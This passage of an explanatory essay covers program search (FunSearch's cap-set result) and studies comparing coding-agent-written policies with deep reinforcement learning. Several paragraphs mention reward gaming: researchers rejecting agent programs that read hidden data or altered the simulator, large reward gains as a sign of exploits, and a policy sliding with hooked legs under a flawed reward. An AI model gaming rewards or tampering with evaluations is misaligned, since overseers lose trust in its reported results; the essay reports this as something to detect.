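Searching over programs can also increase capability. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, improves a short function using much the same loop as AlphaEvolve. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid that wraps around at its edges, with no three on a line. Each point has eight coordinates, and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2.

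Each of the 3⁸, or 6,561, points can be in or out of the set, so there are 2⁶⁵⁶¹ possible sets. FunSearch searches for a function that gives each point a priority, instead of searching through the sets themselves. A fixed piece of code then goes through the points from highest priority to lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a line. This produced a set of 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496.

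As with AlphaEvolve's graphs, a good set can have a much shorter description than a list of its points. Choosing 512 points out of 6,561 takes about 2,600 bits, while a function built from 40 choices among eight options takes 120. Here is a very simple rule:

```
choose every point with no coordinate equal to 2
```

On any line in this grid, each coordinate either stays the same or takes all three values. If a rule excludes the value 2, every coordinate has to stay the same, so no three different points can form a line. In eight dimensions, this rule gives a valid set of 2⁸, or 256, points, half the size of the record. The same rule works in any number of dimensions. A small change to a rule can rearrange hundreds of points at once, whereas a direct search would have to move them one by one through many worse sets.

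Searching over programs loses its advantage if the best object has no pattern, because the program would then have to list the object's parts. A pattern also doesn't prevent gaming. In the cap-set problem, strange functions are harmless because the fixed code never adds a point that completes a line, so no function can produce a larger set by breaking that rule.

### Coding agents against deep reinforcement learning

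Several studies from 2026 compare programs written by coding agents with neural policies. The most careful, *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026), covers 13 simulated tasks, such as reducing the drag of a fluid on a surface. Both methods had the same observations, actions, rewards and number of simulation steps, and the researchers rejected any program that read hidden data or altered the simulator. The best program beat the best neural policy on eight tasks, equalled it on two and lost on three. In one turbulent channel, the program cut drag by nearly 40 percent, while the neural policy cut it by about 30 percent.

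One of the programs controls jets that smooth waves in a thin film of liquid. It measures the shape of each wave upstream of a jet, waits 11 steps for the wave to arrive, and then fires the jet. An engineer can follow that reasoning, but not why the constants in the code have the values they do.

The result also depended on which agent did the searching. On seven of the tasks, where the best neural score was about 1, programs from OpenAI's Codex averaged 1.13, those from Claude Opus 4.7 0.88, and those from Gemini 3 Pro 0.50. All the agents worked under the same rules, so a weak result from one would be little evidence of what programs can do.

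Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill had a language model write ten Python policies per round and revise the best one. The resulting policies matched or beat deep reinforcement learning on 15 of 19 tasks, and on 11 they needed less than a tenth as many simulation steps. The 15 include two grid worlds that neither method solved. In one early test, the model reproduced a maze's published layout from memory, so the researchers switched to a new maze.

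Three of the 19 tasks are the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations from Pan and colleagues' work on flawed rewards. The programs got higher rewards than the neural policies on traffic and insulin. But each task has only one reward, so the comparison doesn't measure whether the programs would also do better on a separate true objective. A large gain in reward in these simulations is a reason to look for an exploit.

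Results on Atari games are more mixed. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, ran a coding agent on 57 games with two kinds of input. Using the better result for each game, the programs' median score was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is human level, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for two versions of PPO. Choosing the better input afterwards slightly inflates the programs' score. In *Code to Control* (2026), programs beat PPO on all six games when PPO was trained for 100,000 steps, but on only three when it was trained for 20 million.

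In most of these comparisons, only the programs have a strong human prior, so the gains may come from the prior and not from the code. Gumin and colleagues' simple search helps separate the two because it uses no language model, and it still beat PPO on nine of the 14 games. In dodgeball, where a character has to pick up a ball, throw it and hit a moving target before it earns anything, the simple search scored 12 and PPO scored 0. Some human prior remains in the language's words for the ball and the target, but a designer can supply those without a language model.

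### When the cost is small and when it is large

The restriction is likely to reduce capability only slightly, or even increase it, when a few meaningful measurements describe the situation and the actions correspond to steps a person would name. Karel's grids and the flow-control tasks meet both conditions. More information doesn't necessarily help. When Garnier and colleagues gave the coding agent data from the whole flow instead of a few sensors, its best program's score fell from −0.12 to −0.33. In another task, cutting the number of measurements from 192 to 48 made almost no difference.

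Fine motor control is harder for legible programs. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's programs did well when they could set where a robot's hand should move, but fell behind on four of six tasks where they had to set the force at each joint. Weng's coding agent reached about 6,000 points with a four-legged robot, in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning, but its rules for walking reached only about 3,160. The rest came from planning ahead in a copy of the simulator at every step. Garnier and colleagues' rules would have forbidden this, and a real robot has no perfect copy of the world to plan in.

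The restriction can limit perception even more. Weng's programs found the ball and paddle in Breakout by their colours and reached the maximum score. But Weng can't imagine an agent writing ordinary code, without a neural network, that recognises the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Long tasks with few rewards are difficult too. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best run scored 400 points with a program that replayed a fixed route of 86 moves and so was barely a policy.

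For these tasks, a designer can restrict only part of the system. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes code that decides where a humanoid robot should stand and reach, and a separate low-level policy moves the body. Similarly, a learned object detector can supply a program's observations. The restriction then covers the decisions but not the learned parts, which need their own tests. If a flawed reward has taught the low-level policy to move by hooking the robot's legs together and sliding along the ground, a readable command to walk to the table won't prevent that behavior.
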